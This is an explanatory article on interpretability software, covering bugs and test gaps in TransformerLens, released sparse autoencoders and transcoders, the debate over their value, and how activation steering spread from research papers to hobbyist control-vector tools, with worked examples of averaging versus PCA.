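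In late 2024, a contributor with the username degenfabian proposed that TransformerLens stop adding a start-of-text marker by default to prompts for Bloom, a family of multilingual open models. Bloom's own tokenizer does not add the marker, so TransformerLens and Hugging Face were running the model on different inputs, and their predictions could not be expected to match. degenfabian also wrote the fix, according to Ecosyste.ms' index *TransformerLensOrg/TransformerLens issues and pull requests*. TransformerLens' *Releases* lists the fix in version 2.9.0, a further change to Bloom's configuration in 2.10.0, and the same correction for Qwen models in 2.11.0. The same contributor found and fixed a separate fault that made Bloom produce "weird outputs" when the library reused stored computations for earlier tokens.

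It's hard to write a rule that prevents this mistake. TransformerLens' maintainers point out in *Contributing* that models from the same family often differ, and that a chat version may use the marker when the base version doesn't. The configuration files aren't reliable either. In those from the company Cohere, the tokenizer is set to add no marker, but it adds one anyway. The maintainers recommend running the tokenizer on a word such as "hello" and looking at the first token.

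Llama's position encoding has needed repair more than once. Before an attention head compares one token's query vector with another token's key vector, the model splits both into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair. At position $p$, pair $i$ turns by the angle

$p\,\theta_i, \qquad \theta_i = b^{-2i/d}$

where $d$ is the length of the vector and $b$ is a constant called the base. The comparison then depends only on the distance between the two tokens. Llama 2 has a base of 10,000 and Llama 3 has 500,000. With $d = 128$, the pair $i = 32$ turns by 0.01 radians per token under the first base and by 0.0014 under the second. If a library used the older base for the newer model, two tokens five positions apart would be 2.9 degrees out of line instead of 0.4, a difference that hardly matters. At a distance of 200 tokens, the angles would be 115 degrees and 16 degrees. The model would still look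 healthy on a short prompt and get worse as the text grew.

The notes for TransformerLens 2.8.1 credit an outside contributor, Hzfinfdu, with setting the correct base for Llama 3.1 and adding the adjusted rotation speeds that the model uses for long texts. Another contributor, mntss, fixed Llama's rotation again in version 2.15.1. The notes give no figures for either error, so readers can't tell from them how far off earlier results were. A study of long-range attention in Llama 3.1 that used an older version would be worth rerunning.

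Some errors can't be detected with short prompts. Google's Gemma 2 alternates between layers that attend to the whole text and layers that attend only to the most recent 4,096 tokens. In late 2024, a user called huangxt39 asked whether TransformerLens had these two kinds of layer in the wrong order, and the maintainers labelled the question an implementation inaccuracy. Both kinds attend to the whole text when it is shorter than 4,096 tokens, so a swap would affect research on long documents but not an experiment like the one with John and Mary.

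TransformerBridge avoids most of these problems because it runs Hugging Face's code. For some models, though, it recomputes the attention step to give hooks access to it, which can introduce errors. Commit messages in the main TransformerLens repository, *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, describe one such error from 2026. Some models rotate neighbouring entries of a vector together, while others pair each entry in the first half with one in the second half. The bridge read the setting that distinguishes them but never applied it, so the recomputed attention was off by about 0.005. The error surfaced when a contributor, with an AI model as co-author, added support for GLM-4.7-Flash, a Chinese open model. DeepSeek-V3 uses the same setting, but its integration tests had not detected the error, and they passed unchanged after the repair.

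A bug that stops everyone gets fixed much faster. After the release of version 2.9.0, a user reported that TransformerLens no longer imported because a required package was missing. The report, the fix, and the pull request for the release containing the fix have consecutive numbers in the project's list, 785 to 787. By contrast, issue 801, which concerned padding, was still open about two months after a user posted it.

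### Padding

To run several prompts at once, a library makes them the same length by adding padding tokens before or after the text of the shorter ones. The model must then ignore the padding, and the researcher must know where the real text ends. If the padding comes after the text, an experiment that reads "the last token" will read padding instead of the prompt's final token.

In issue 801, spfrommer reported that TransformerLens and Hugging Face padded on different sides. degenfabian traced this to a setting that always defaulted to "right" and proposed a fix. The proposal was still pending in February 2025.

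A related fault later turned up in circuit-tracer, which builds its attribution graphs on top of TransformerLens. The user louislichen reported it in *Batch vs single prompt outputs differ when using ReplacementModel*. The user had already seen TransformerLens give different results for a batch of prompts and for the same prompts run one at a time, and had removed the difference with a patch proposed in that project's repository. The discrepancy returned in circuit-tracer's ReplacementModel, which runs a language model with transcoders in place of its feed-forward blocks, when louislichen tested Llama 3.1 8B with a transcoder for the first layer.

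louislichen asks whether ReplacementModel changes the padding or the attention mask, the table that tells the model which tokens to ignore. The mask seems the more likely culprit. Padding on the left moves all the real tokens along by the same number of positions, and Llama's rotations depend only on distances, so the shift alone should do no harm. But the issue contains no diagnosis, and as of February 2026 it had no assigned developer and no linked fix. Until one appears, running the prompts one at a time is slower but avoids padding altogether.

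### A hook that returns nothing

Researchers can also introduce silent bugs through their own hooks. A common mistake is forgetting to return the edited activation, in which case PyTorch continues with the original.

Whether the edit takes effect then depends on how the researcher wrote it. The line `value = value * 0` creates a new array and gives it the old name inside the function. Without `return value` at the end, the new array is lost when the function finishes, and the model runs as if there were no hook. The line `value[:] = 0` overwrites the numbers in the existing array, so the model normally uses the edited values even if the function returns nothing. The two lines look almost the same, and both run without a warning.

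The clearest symptom of a hook with a missing `return` is a patched run whose output equals the unpatched one to the last digit. The fault is harder to notice when only some of the hooks in an experiment have it, because the scores then just look noisy. Adding the `return` takes seconds, but only the researcher is in a position to find the error. One way to check is to zero an entire early layer with the same style of hook. If the predictions don't get much worse, the hook isn't having any effect.

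When a hook overwrites an activation, it can also change a "before" value saved earlier in the run, because the two may share memory. NNsight's guide tells users to clone the activation before overwriting it if they want to keep the original.

### Telling a bug from rounding

Two correct programs rarely produce identical numbers, because computers round after every operation and the rounding depends on the order of operations. The limit given earlier for a normal difference at 32-bit precision, 0.00005, applies only to the plain version of attention. With PyTorch's faster attention routine, TransformerLens' maintainers accept differences of up to 0.0005, which makes bugs easier to miss. They therefore ask contributors to turn off the faster routine in both programs before comparing them.

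A threshold can't decide what a small difference means, since a wrong constant somewhere in the model may also shift the output by only 0.00003. The maintainers' answer is to repeat the comparison in 64-bit arithmetic. A 32-bit number carries 24 significant binary digits and a 64-bit number carries 53, so rounding errors should shrink by a factor of roughly

$2^{53-24} = 2^{29} \approx 5 \times 10^{8}$

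The gap of 0.00003 drops to about $6 \times 10^{-14}$ if it came from rounding, but stays the same if it came from a wrong constant. The check requires one extra run of each model.

The rotation error in TransformerBridge shows why numerical precision matters. The error was 0.005, fifty times the level that the maintainers regard as suspicious in 32-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic, where the margin is 0.01, it would have passed as noise.

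Once a difference proves real, the contributor looks for where it starts. The maintainers recommend loading the model with raw weights, so that weight processing can't be the cause, and turning off dropout, which adds randomness. The contributor runs a single token first, then five to ten, then a longer text. For each input, they compare the embeddings of the two versions, then the residual stream after every layer, and look for the first place where the numbers differ. This comparison is easy because Hugging Face models can return the residual stream themselves, but looking inside a layer requires adding hooks to the Hugging Face model as well.

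The pattern of agreement and disagreement often identifies the fault. The maintainers keep a list of causes in order of frequency, and these are some of the entries:

| Symptom | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Logits wrong, though queries, keys and values are close | Wrong base or scaling in the position encoding |
| Attention output wrong, though queries, keys and values match | Wrong number of key and value heads |
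| Embeddings already wrong | Missing scale factor, as in Gemma |
| Residual stream off by a constant scale | Model stores $\gamma - 1$ and the loader did not add 1 |
| Attention collapses onto a single token | Missing cap on the attention scores |

Position encoding is at the top of the list, but a one-token test can't detect errors in it. With only one token, a head can attend only to that token, so its attention weight is 1 whatever the rotation. The maintainers' short script for quick comparisons also uses one token. A contributor who ran only that script could approve a model with the wrong rotary base, a broken mask or Gemma's layers in the wrong order. The longer inputs later in the procedure catch a wrong base, but they would need more than 4,096 tokens to expose the Gemma error.

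Some differences that look like errors are harmless. When the contributor who repaired the rotation setting added Bamba, an IBM model, the text generated through TransformerBridge differed from Hugging Face's in its final token. The bridge's outputs matched those of the model it wrapped bit for bit. But the results from Hugging Face's own code varied by 0.019 depending on whether it reused stored computations, and the two leading candidates for the final token were only 0.0027 apart, so rounding determined which one was generated. The test used a tiny model with random weights, where such close calls are more common than in a trained model.

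### What the automatic tests leave out

TransformerLens has a large set of automated tests that run on proposed changes. They are meant to stop a repair in one place from breaking something else, but they have considerable gaps.

The tests use small models. TransformerLens' *Tests* tells contributors to stick to a list of cached models, such as GPT-2, the 560-million-parameter Bloom and some toy transformers, because the project's servers run the tests on ordinary processors. Even the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 is too large for some of the automatic runs. According to TransformerLens' *Test Quarantines*, the maintainers' inventory of disabled tests, tests on several graphics chips run only on contributors' own machines. Most researchers who study a large model therefore use hardware and model sizes that the automatic tests don't cover.

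For larger models, the maintainers have a separate verification script that contributors run by hand. It compares the bridge's output with Hugging Face's, tests the hooks and the weight processing, and scores some generated text. A low text score doesn't fail a model, but the maintainers warn that it may point to a real error, such as the wrong default for the start-of-text marker that affected Bloom and Qwen. Some models are too big for the contributor's hardware. For MiniMax-M2, which has more than 100 billion parameters, the contributor ran the script on a tiny version with random weights, and the project's registry lists the full model as unverified. The 9,000 models that TransformerLens loads can therefore include some whose outputs no one has checked.

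The most serious gap in testing concerns HookedTransformer, the older loading system. Three whole files of its acceptance tests, which run complete models from end to end, are switched off. The recorded reason is "test pollution", meaning that a test's result can depend on which tests ran before it. In their contributors' guide, the maintainers warn that changes to HookedTransformer now "land essentially untested at the acceptance level". A coverage report that TransformerLens published on 9 May 2026 shows that the remaining tests execute 66 per cent of the 827 statements in the main file, leaving about 280 that no test runs. The tests don't necessarily check the results of the statements they do execute.

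New research is supposed to move to TransformerBridge, but anyone reproducing an older GPT-2 result will want HookedTransformer, which has the weakest protection. The disabled tests also include checks that activation patching gives the same results in both systems, which would be especially useful to anyone moving an old experiment to TransformerBridge. The maintainers admit that drift between the two systems has been "a steady source of bugs" and ask contributors to make any change in behaviour in both systems at once.

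The gaps in testing are at least public, because every disabled test has an entry that gives a reason and usually a condition for turning it back on. A researcher who depends on a feature can look up whether anyone is testing it.

### The maintainers and their money

The release notes for the ten versions of TransformerLens from 2.9.0 to 2.15.1 list 43 changes. degenfabian made 18 of them, Meyer made 16, and eight other people made the remaining nine. These counts are a poor measure of effort, since nine of degenfabian's changes removed the same style of array multiplication from one function after another, but they do show how few people the project relied on. Many of the other eight look like users who needed one thing to work. For instance, thisnick reported that TransformerLens couldn't load Llama 3.3 70B properly, then supplied the fix released in version 2.15.0.

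Funding even one full-time maintainer required a public appeal. On Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects, Meyer asked for $10,000 to work on TransformerBridge for two months and $3,000 for a mentee named Fabian, almost certainly degenfabian. With $30,000 in total, Meyer could have maintained the library for the rest of 2025. That is at most $60 for each of the 500 or more public repositories that depend on the package.

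Nanda, who was no longer involved in running the library, had suggested that Meyer apply, and funded the two months. In a comment on the appeal, Nanda disclosed a conflict of interest as the library's creator, whose own projects would benefit from the work, though without any financial gain. Meyer later reported that full-time development had funding until the end of the year.

Meyer joined the project with almost 15 years of experience as a software engineer, in fields from embedded computing to programming interface design. Larson, who succeeded Meyer, has a similar background. The two had worked together in an earlier job, and Meyer introduced Larson to the library. Larson followed the work on version 3 from the summer of 2025, began contributing that autumn and took over in February 2026, when Meyer needed to step back. The handover went smoothly enough for version 3.0 to come out two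 months later, but it depended on Meyer knowing somebody willing to do the job.

Professional engineers are well placed to repair the test suite and keep up with Hugging Face's releases. They are less likely to notice that an attribution chart for a particular attention head looks wrong, because that takes someone who knows the head. Larson has asked people who move large projects to version 3 to report anything that has stopped working. These reports should catch errors that crash a program. But if a notebook still runs and now plots different values, no one will report the change unless the notebook's owner kept the old figures and compares them.

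## How released model parts, demos and courses direct research

A researcher who wants to patch activations can pick any of the thousands of models that TransformerLens loads. Reading a model's sparse features also requires a sparse autoencoder or transcoder trained on that model, usually one for each layer. A set trained on Google's Gemma does not work on Meta's Llama. Loading a set that someone else has released takes only a few lines of code, so released sets influence which models and layers people study, and sometimes which tasks.

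### Training costs far more than loading

A single sparse autoencoder is fairly small. Activations in Gemma 2 2B, an open model from 2024, have 2,304 entries, and a common size for its autoencoders is 16,384 features, so the encoder and decoder together hold about 75 million numbers. The expense comes from covering a whole model. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) relies on public transcoders for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 163,840 features per layer. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 has 36 layers and activations of 2,560 entries, which gives

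$2 \times 2{,}560 \times 163{,}840 \times 36 \approx 3 \times 10^{10}$

or 30 billion numbers, more than seven times as many as the model itself has.

Cross-layer transcoders are even larger for their number of features, because each feature reads at one layer and writes to that layer and every later one. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes one for GPT-2 small with 49,152 features per layer. Its 12 encoders and 78 decoders have about 3.4 billion parameters, while GPT-2 small has 124 million. Goodfire trained it on activations from 100 million tokens of text.

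Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025 for the Gemma 3 models, is at the top of the range. Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2* quotes the company as saying it stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) contrast the resources needed for such suites with those needed for steering vectors and probes. A researcher can make a steering vector for almost any open model in an afternoon.

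### From released weights to a graph

SAELens contains training code and also downloads trained autoencoders when the user supplies the names of a release and a layer. Choosing which autoencoder to load is harder, since a release may hold several for the same layer. They differ in width (the number of features) and sparsity (the average number of features active at once).

The first Gemma Scope, from 2024, has a "canonical" autoencoder for each layer, with about 100 active features. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used these through SAELens. Gemma Scope had no canonical transcoders, and the SAELens version in use couldn't load transcoders, so the researchers picked files by hand. In the first eleven layers, the transcoders they picked average between 70 and 115 active features. Another team could easily have picked different ones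 and still reported that it used "Gemma Scope transcoders".

Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends autoencoders with 262,000 features, 30 to 60 of them active, for most people interested in a model's behaviour. The release includes autoencoders for every layer, but the recommended files cover only four, at 25, 50, 65 and 85 per cent of the model's depth. Anyone who follows the advice will therefore look for a behaviour at those four depths.

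Neuronpedia then makes the features readable by showing, for each one, the texts that activate it, the words it promotes and a short label written by a language model. Visitors can search more than 50 million features and vectors, and steer a model with them, without running any code. Its founder, Johnny Lin, released the website's code and four terabytes of data in March 2025 (Lin, 2025, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*). Neuronpedia and SAELens now belong to the same organisation.

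The labels are a weak point because a reader may accept one without checking the texts. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests them across languages, scripts and rewordings. It uses standard public models, autoencoders and labels in order to audit what practitioners use.

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) divides circuit analysis into four steps: train the sparse networks, find the features that matter for one prediction, display them as a graph, and test the graph by intervening on the model. Several libraries covered the first step, but only one supported finding the circuits. Hanna and colleagues write that many studies used sparse autoencoders but few assembled features into circuits. That pattern fits the idea that missing software held the research back, although they have an interest in saying so because they built the software.

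The library depends on a simplification introduced by researchers at Anthropic. It freezes the attention weights and the normalisation divisors at the values they take on the prompt, which makes every path between two features linear. If feature $s$ has strength $z_s$, its direct effect on the input of a later feature $t$ is

$A_{s \to t} = z_s\, w_{s \to t}$

where $w_{s \to t}$ is a constant for that prompt. A feature of strength 3 with a connection of 0.5 contributes 1.5. One backward pass gives all the effects on a single target, and repeating it for the other targets fills in the graph. Error nodes stand for whatever the transcoders failed to copy. If most of the influence in a graph starts at error nodes, the graph explains very little.

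Hanna and colleagues demonstrated the method on a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found a group of Texas features in Gemma 2 2B, as Lindsey and colleagues had found in Anthropic's models. They multiplied the strengths of those features by −4 and raised features for California to ten times their original value. The model's top answer changed from "Austin", with a probability of 44 per cent, to "Sacramento", with a probability of 30 per cent.

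Freezing the attention weights makes the tool less suitable for some tasks. The graph can show what an attention head carried to the last token, but not why the head attended to "Mary" instead of "John", and most of the circuit in the John and Mary task serves to make that choice. Goodfire said it chose its task partly because the task relies heavily on feed-forward blocks, which transcoders imitate.

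### Courses and GPT-2 small

Many newcomers learn these operations from the notebooks of ARENA, a training programme for AI safety researchers. According to TransformerLens' front page, students write GPT-2 from scratch, study heads that continue repeated patterns, and replicate the John and Mary circuit with logit attribution and activation patching. The notebooks include solutions and are "full of snippets to copy".

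Callum McDougall, who wrote the ARENA exercises, is also the first author of the Gemma Scope 2 paper. Google DeepMind's announcement said that the ARENA material would switch from the 2024 autoencoders to those in Gemma Scope 2, so a release by one laboratory can change what the next group of students practises on. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) still sends beginners to the demo of the original Gemma Scope because it is easier to follow.

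GPT-2 small also appears in the examples for newer tools. TransformerLens' quick start loads it, and the sample code on the model card for Google's *Gemma Scope 2* uses an autoencoder for GPT-2 small as its loading example. Neuronpedia lists at least three sets of autoencoders for the model, one of them from OpenAI.

Besides being convenient, a well-studied model gives researchers earlier findings to compare their results with. Goodfire trained its own transcoders, so it could have chosen another small model. It chose GPT-2 small because earlier researchers had worked out how the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the answer must be a later year. They had found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress years before it. Goodfire's features also favoured large numbers, but the most influential one hardly responded to the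 starting year, so it could promote 62 even when the starting year ended in 90. Without the earlier work on GPT-2 small, Goodfire would have had no known neurons to compare this feature with.

### The releases of 2025 and 2026

Sparse features are no longer the only ready-made option. In May 2026 Anthropic released code and trained models for natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. The verbaliser turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. Training reduces

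$\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert_2^2, \qquad z \sim \text{AV}(h)$

where AV is the verbaliser and AR the reconstructor. Both start by learning from summaries that Claude wrote, which is enough to recover 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning raises this to between 60 and 80 per cent.

The loss doesn't require the text to be true. The descriptions often have the right theme but made-up details, such as a king who isn't in the original passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, and they confirm their case studies with other methods.

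Few outsiders could train such a pair for a large model, because the verbaliser is a full copy of the model under study and the reconstructor is a copy of its layers up to the one being read. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) describes two pairs that Neuronpedia serves, for layer 41 of Gemma 3 27B and layer 53 of Llama 3.3 70B. Llama 3.3 has 80 layers, so its pair is the whole model plus about two-thirds of a second copy. Free users can request 120 explanations an hour, each covering up to 16 tokens.

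The fixed layer could matter. In one test on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers edited a description so that a planned rhyme changed from "rabbit" to "mouse", converted the edit into a steering vector, and got the new rhyme about half the time. They suggest that the other attempts may have failed because the plan has more effect at a different layer. Users of the public versions can't try another layer to test this. Lin and Chanin ask for contributed autoencoders, which would help, and for benchmarks that are hard to game.

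Alibaba released Qwen-Scope, a toolkit with sparse autoencoders for Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Alibaba Cloud presents it partly as an engineering aid for controlling output, sorting and generating data, and improving training. Volunteers have contributed other sets of autoencoders. Neuronpedia credits David Chanin with sets for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, and Bartosz Cywinski with one for Olmo 3 32B. Many volunteer sets cover only a single middle layer of the model.

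| Released parts | Models | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders and transcoders | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | All |
| Gemma Scope 2 cross-layer transcoders | Gemma 3 270M and 1B | All |
| circuit-tracer's per-layer transcoders | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B; Llama 3.2 1B | All |
| circuit-tracer's cross-layer transcoders | Gemma 2 2B; Llama 3.2 1B | All |
| Adam Karvonen's autoencoders | Qwen3 1.7B, 8B, 14B and 32B | One each on Neuronpedia |
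| Anthropic's natural language autoencoders | Gemma 3 27B; Llama 3.3 70B | One each on Neuronpedia |

### Do the tools narrow what researchers study?

Neuronpedia offers a narrow range of models. Of the 40 on its front page, 18 are versions of Gemma and 12 are versions of Qwen. Google and Alibaba make interpretability tools for their own models, while outsiders have done most of that work for Llama. However, the list of available models is weak evidence of how often people use each one.

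A count across published papers would be better evidence. For each work they reviewed in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) recorded the model architecture, its scale, the technique and whether the code was open, but they don't publish the totals. They conclude that most detailed circuit analyses concern small models, narrow tasks or synthetic benchmarks, and that a substantial gap separates GPT-2 small from the largest systems. This is an informed judgement, but it doesn't show how much of the pattern comes from the tools.

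*Transformer Key-Value Memories* shows how these limits work in practice. It compares a model's own feed-forward neurons with sparse autoencoders and transcoders, but the comparison is incomplete because its researchers knew of no public transcoders for Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B or Pythia 70M. They may have missed a set for Llama. A year later, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) used transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B and credited them to a 2024 release. Either the files appeared late or they were hard to find. If they were hard to find, better indexing would have helped more than training more transcoders.

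Released parts can also make it practical to study more questions. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* needed comparable transcoders for models of several sizes, and the Qwen3 collection provided them. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* covers eleven models from three companies, which would have been a very large training project for a single team.

Limited computing resources explain some choices that look like a matter of availability. Google's free Colab notebooks can run circuit-tracer only on Gemma 2 2B, because they offer 12.7 gigabytes of ordinary memory and 15 gigabytes of graphics memory. Since version 0.3.1, the library has accepted any model in Hugging Face's Transformers library, but the user still needs transcoders for every layer and a machine that can hold the model. Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* reports that the company had to modify an inference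 server to apply core interpretability techniques to Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, in one overnight run.

It is also getting easier for individuals to train their own sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* is a self-trained set of SAEs for all 64 layers of a 27-billion-parameter model, with 110 million tokens of training text per layer. Based on its published dimensions, the set has about 27 billion parameters, as many as the model. Its maker wanted features for training a companion model on code, and trained the SAEs rather than wait for a laboratory to supply them.

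Researchers who can train their own parts may also keep using an old model because it makes comparison easier. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) trains new autoencoders with SAELens on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and also evaluates the original Gemma Scope autoencoders for that layer. Gemma 4 was already out, but a newer model would not have provided such an established reference for the new method. Goodfire chose GPT-2 small for the same reason.

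Tools narrow research that depends on large trained parts, especially for people without much computing power. They explain much less of the narrowing in work that uses only activations, such as patching and simple steering. Researchers who stay with GPT-2 small for that work are choosing a model that needs little compute and has known answers, even though thousands of others load just as easily.

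How much this matters depends on whether results carry over to other models. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) warns that the available models are not a representative sample, because research and commercial interests determine which ones exist. He studied attention heads that attend to the previous token, using nine training runs for each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of open research models. The heads appeared at about the same point in training, after roughly 2 billion tokens, but their positions in the model varied between runs and especially between sizes.

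That evidence suggests that the types of heads found in GPT-2 small are a better guide to other models than their exact locations, such as layer 7. Even claims about types of heads may fail when the architecture changes. Sawant and Krejčí describe research on Mamba, an attention-free model that performs the John and Mary task with a different mechanism. It uses convolutions to shift the names by one position and does key operations in layer 39.

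### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for sparse autoencoders. The team had tested whether the autoencoders help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts absent from the training data, and found that ordinary linear probes did better.

A linear probe multiplies an activation $x$ by a list of weights fitted to labelled examples. A second kind of probe uses the sparse autoencoder's feature strengths $h$ instead. Because the autoencoder computes $h$ from $x$, the features can't contain information that the activation lacks, and they may contain less because the autoencoder copies $x$ imperfectly. The second probe might still have generalised better, if one clean "harmful request" feature responded to new kinds of prompt more reliably than a direction fitted to old ones. The test didn't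 show that advantage, and the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

Steering produced a similar dispute. Stanford researchers released a benchmark in *AxBench: Steering LLMs? Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders*. Another team answered with *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*. An AxBench co-author responded with a rap, documented in *Methodological disaster zone* (2026). Both papers could be right if the result depends on how researchers select and apply the features. Sawant and Krejčí also cite a hybrid method that chooses features first and then builds a steering vector from them. On Gemma 2 models, it beat both direct amplification of features and the usual averaged difference between prompts.

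Defenders of sparse autoencoders can also argue that detection and steering are the wrong tests. A probe needs labelled examples, so its user must already know what to look for. Sawant and Krejčí stress that sparse autoencoders can find representations nobody thought to search for. This argument is stronger than the one from steering, but harder to test. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no agreed measure of an autoencoder's quality, and they list comparisons with simple baselines among the open problems for users of Gemma Scope 2.

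Critics also question whether the trained parts add much to the model's own neurons. According to the titles of the two comparisons described above, feed-forward neurons are "nearly as interpretable" as sparse autoencoders, and many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". If that holds up across models, some researchers could skip the compute-intensive training step for feed-forward blocks. The question would remain open for the residual stream, which has no neurons of its own.

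Use of the method continued after Google DeepMind made it a lower priority. Nine months after the negative results, the same team released a much larger suite, though it still said it had moved away from basic research on such tools. Google DeepMind (2025) credits the first suite with enabling work on hallucination, on secret knowledge in models, and on training safer models. Alibaba and the volunteers then released similar tools for newer models.

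Ready-made tools probably helped, since even a researcher who doubts the method can try it with little effort. But demand also led to new tools. McDougall and colleagues say they built Gemma Scope 2 in response to a surge of work with sparse autoencoders. The infrastructure doesn't limit people to one method either, as Neuronpedia now also features natural language autoencoders, the Jacobian lens and a tool for browsing attention heads. Critics also benefit from the public releases. Both comparisons with neurons used public transcoders, and Neuronpedia hosts AxBench's features alongside those from sparse autoencoders, which the AxBench paper criticizes.

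## How steering spread from research papers to hobbyists' software

A steering vector takes minutes to make and needs no trained parts besides the model, so hobbyists could try the method as soon as someone explained it. Between May 2023 and April 2026, steering went from research code to a command that a user types into a chat window. Several programmers rewrote the method during that time, and their versions don't all compute the same vector.

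### From two papers to a blog post

In May 2023, Alexander Turner and colleagues published a method called activation addition. They ran GPT-2 XL on two short contrasting prompts, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added the difference to the model's activations while it generated text. The method let interpretability researchers change a model's behaviour without training it or collecting labelled examples.

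That October, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) made steering part of a wider programme they called representation engineering. Drawing on cognitive neuroscience, they studied activation patterns across many neurons instead of single neurons or circuits, and used these patterns to monitor and control models. They also released their code, which mainly helped other researchers repeat or extend the experiments.

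Scott Alexander brought the idea to a general audience in January 2024, when he explained the paper in *The Road To Honest AI* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Theia Vogel created the repeng repository on 21 January, according to the *repeng* page on the software index ecosyste.ms. Vogel's illustrated post to go with it, *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*, includes a complete script for making a control vector. Anyone who could run a Python notebook on a suitable graphics card could now make one in about a minute, without reading the paper.

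In the post, Vogel steers Mistral-7B, a small open model, towards moods and writing styles. With a "happy" vector, the model said that being an AI was "absolutely fantastic". Subtracting a "lazy" vector made it give two ways to reverse a list in Python, while adding the vector made it give only one. Asked for a story about an idol, the unsteered model wrote about a Korean pop group, while the "creative" version wrote about a figure worshipped by devotees in white robes. The post includes one output per setting, so the examples illustrate the effect but don't show how often it occurs.

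On 18 February, Willison wrote in a blog post, *Representation Engineering*, that the vectors were "surprisingly easy to both create and apply". By December 2024, repeng had 493 stars and 40 forks on GitHub.

### How to make and apply a control vector

Suppose a hobbyist wants a model to sound cheerful. The recipe in Vogel's post has five steps.

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in the trait. One asks the model to act extremely happy and the other asks it to act extremely sad, and both end with the same few words of an unfinished reply.
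2. Run the model on every prompt and record the activation at the last token, at each layer. The last token is the useful one because the model has read the whole prompt by then and is about to choose the next word.
3. Subtract the sad activation from the happy one within each pair.
4. Reduce the differences at each layer to a single direction.
5. Add that direction to the residual stream while the model writes.

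If $h_i^{+}$ and $h_i^{-}$ are the two activations for pair $i$ at some layer, the third step computes

$d_i = h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}$

and the last one is the usual steering step,

$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$

with a separate direction $v$ for each layer. A negative $\alpha$ pushes towards sadness. A control vector is therefore a list of vectors, and the user may apply only some of them. Vogel's script uses 13 of Mistral-7B's 32 layers, leaving out the first fifteen and the last four.

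The prompts in step 1 share endings so that subtracting one activation from the other removes most of the information about the grammar and topic of the unfinished reply. For the honesty vector, Vogel took about 300 short factual statements from Zou and colleagues' dataset and cut each one off at many different points to make a large set of endings. For the laziness vector, Vogel reused a general-purpose set of endings instead, but thought coding questions would work better.

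A steering vector's main practical advantage over a prompt is its adjustable strength. A prompt can tell the model to be cheerful, but it's hard to ask for 40 per cent more cheerfulness. With a vector, the user changes one number. The usable range is limited, though. Vogel found that an honesty vector worked at a strength of 2, but at 3 the model kept repeating a phrase about a global pandemic.

### Averages and principal components

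The method used for step 4 can determine whether the vector has anything to do with the trait. The simplest method averages the differences. Vogel used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most.

Take a model whose activations have just two entries. Let the first track cheerfulness and the second track something irrelevant, such as how formal the text is. Four pairs of prompts give the differences

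$(3, 1), \quad (3, -1), \quad (3, 2), \quad (3, -2)$

The happy prompt scores 3 higher on cheerfulness in every pair, while its formality score is sometimes higher and sometimes lower. The average difference is $(3, 0)$, which points in the cheerful direction, $(1, 0)$.

PCA gives two different answers, depending on whether the program first subtracts the average from the data, a step known as centring. Without centring, it looks for the unit vector $v$ that makes $\sum_i (d_i \cdot v)^2$ as large as possible. The squares of the first entries add up to 36 and those of the second entries to 10, so the answer is again $(1, 0)$. With centring, the data become

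$(0, 1), \quad (0, -1), \quad (0, 2), \quad (0, -2)$

and the only variation left is in formality. The first component is now $(0, 1)$. A user who steers with it will make the model more or less formal and find no change in mood.

One identity explains all three results. If $\mu$ is the average of the $n$ differences and $C$ is their covariance, which describes how they scatter around the average, then

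$\dfrac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i d_i^{\top} = \mu\mu^{\top} + C$

Uncentred PCA finds the main direction of the left-hand side, which contains both terms. Averaging uses only $\mu$, and centred PCA uses only $C$.

Centred PCA still finds the right direction when the trait's strength varies more across the prompts than anything else does. If the four differences were $(1, 1)$, $(5, 1)$, $(1, -1)$ and $(5, -1)$, the average would again be $(3, 0)$, but the size of the cheerfulness effect would now vary from pair to pair. After centring, the squares add up to 16 for cheerfulness and 4 for formality, so the first component is $(1, 0)$, the cheerfulness direction.

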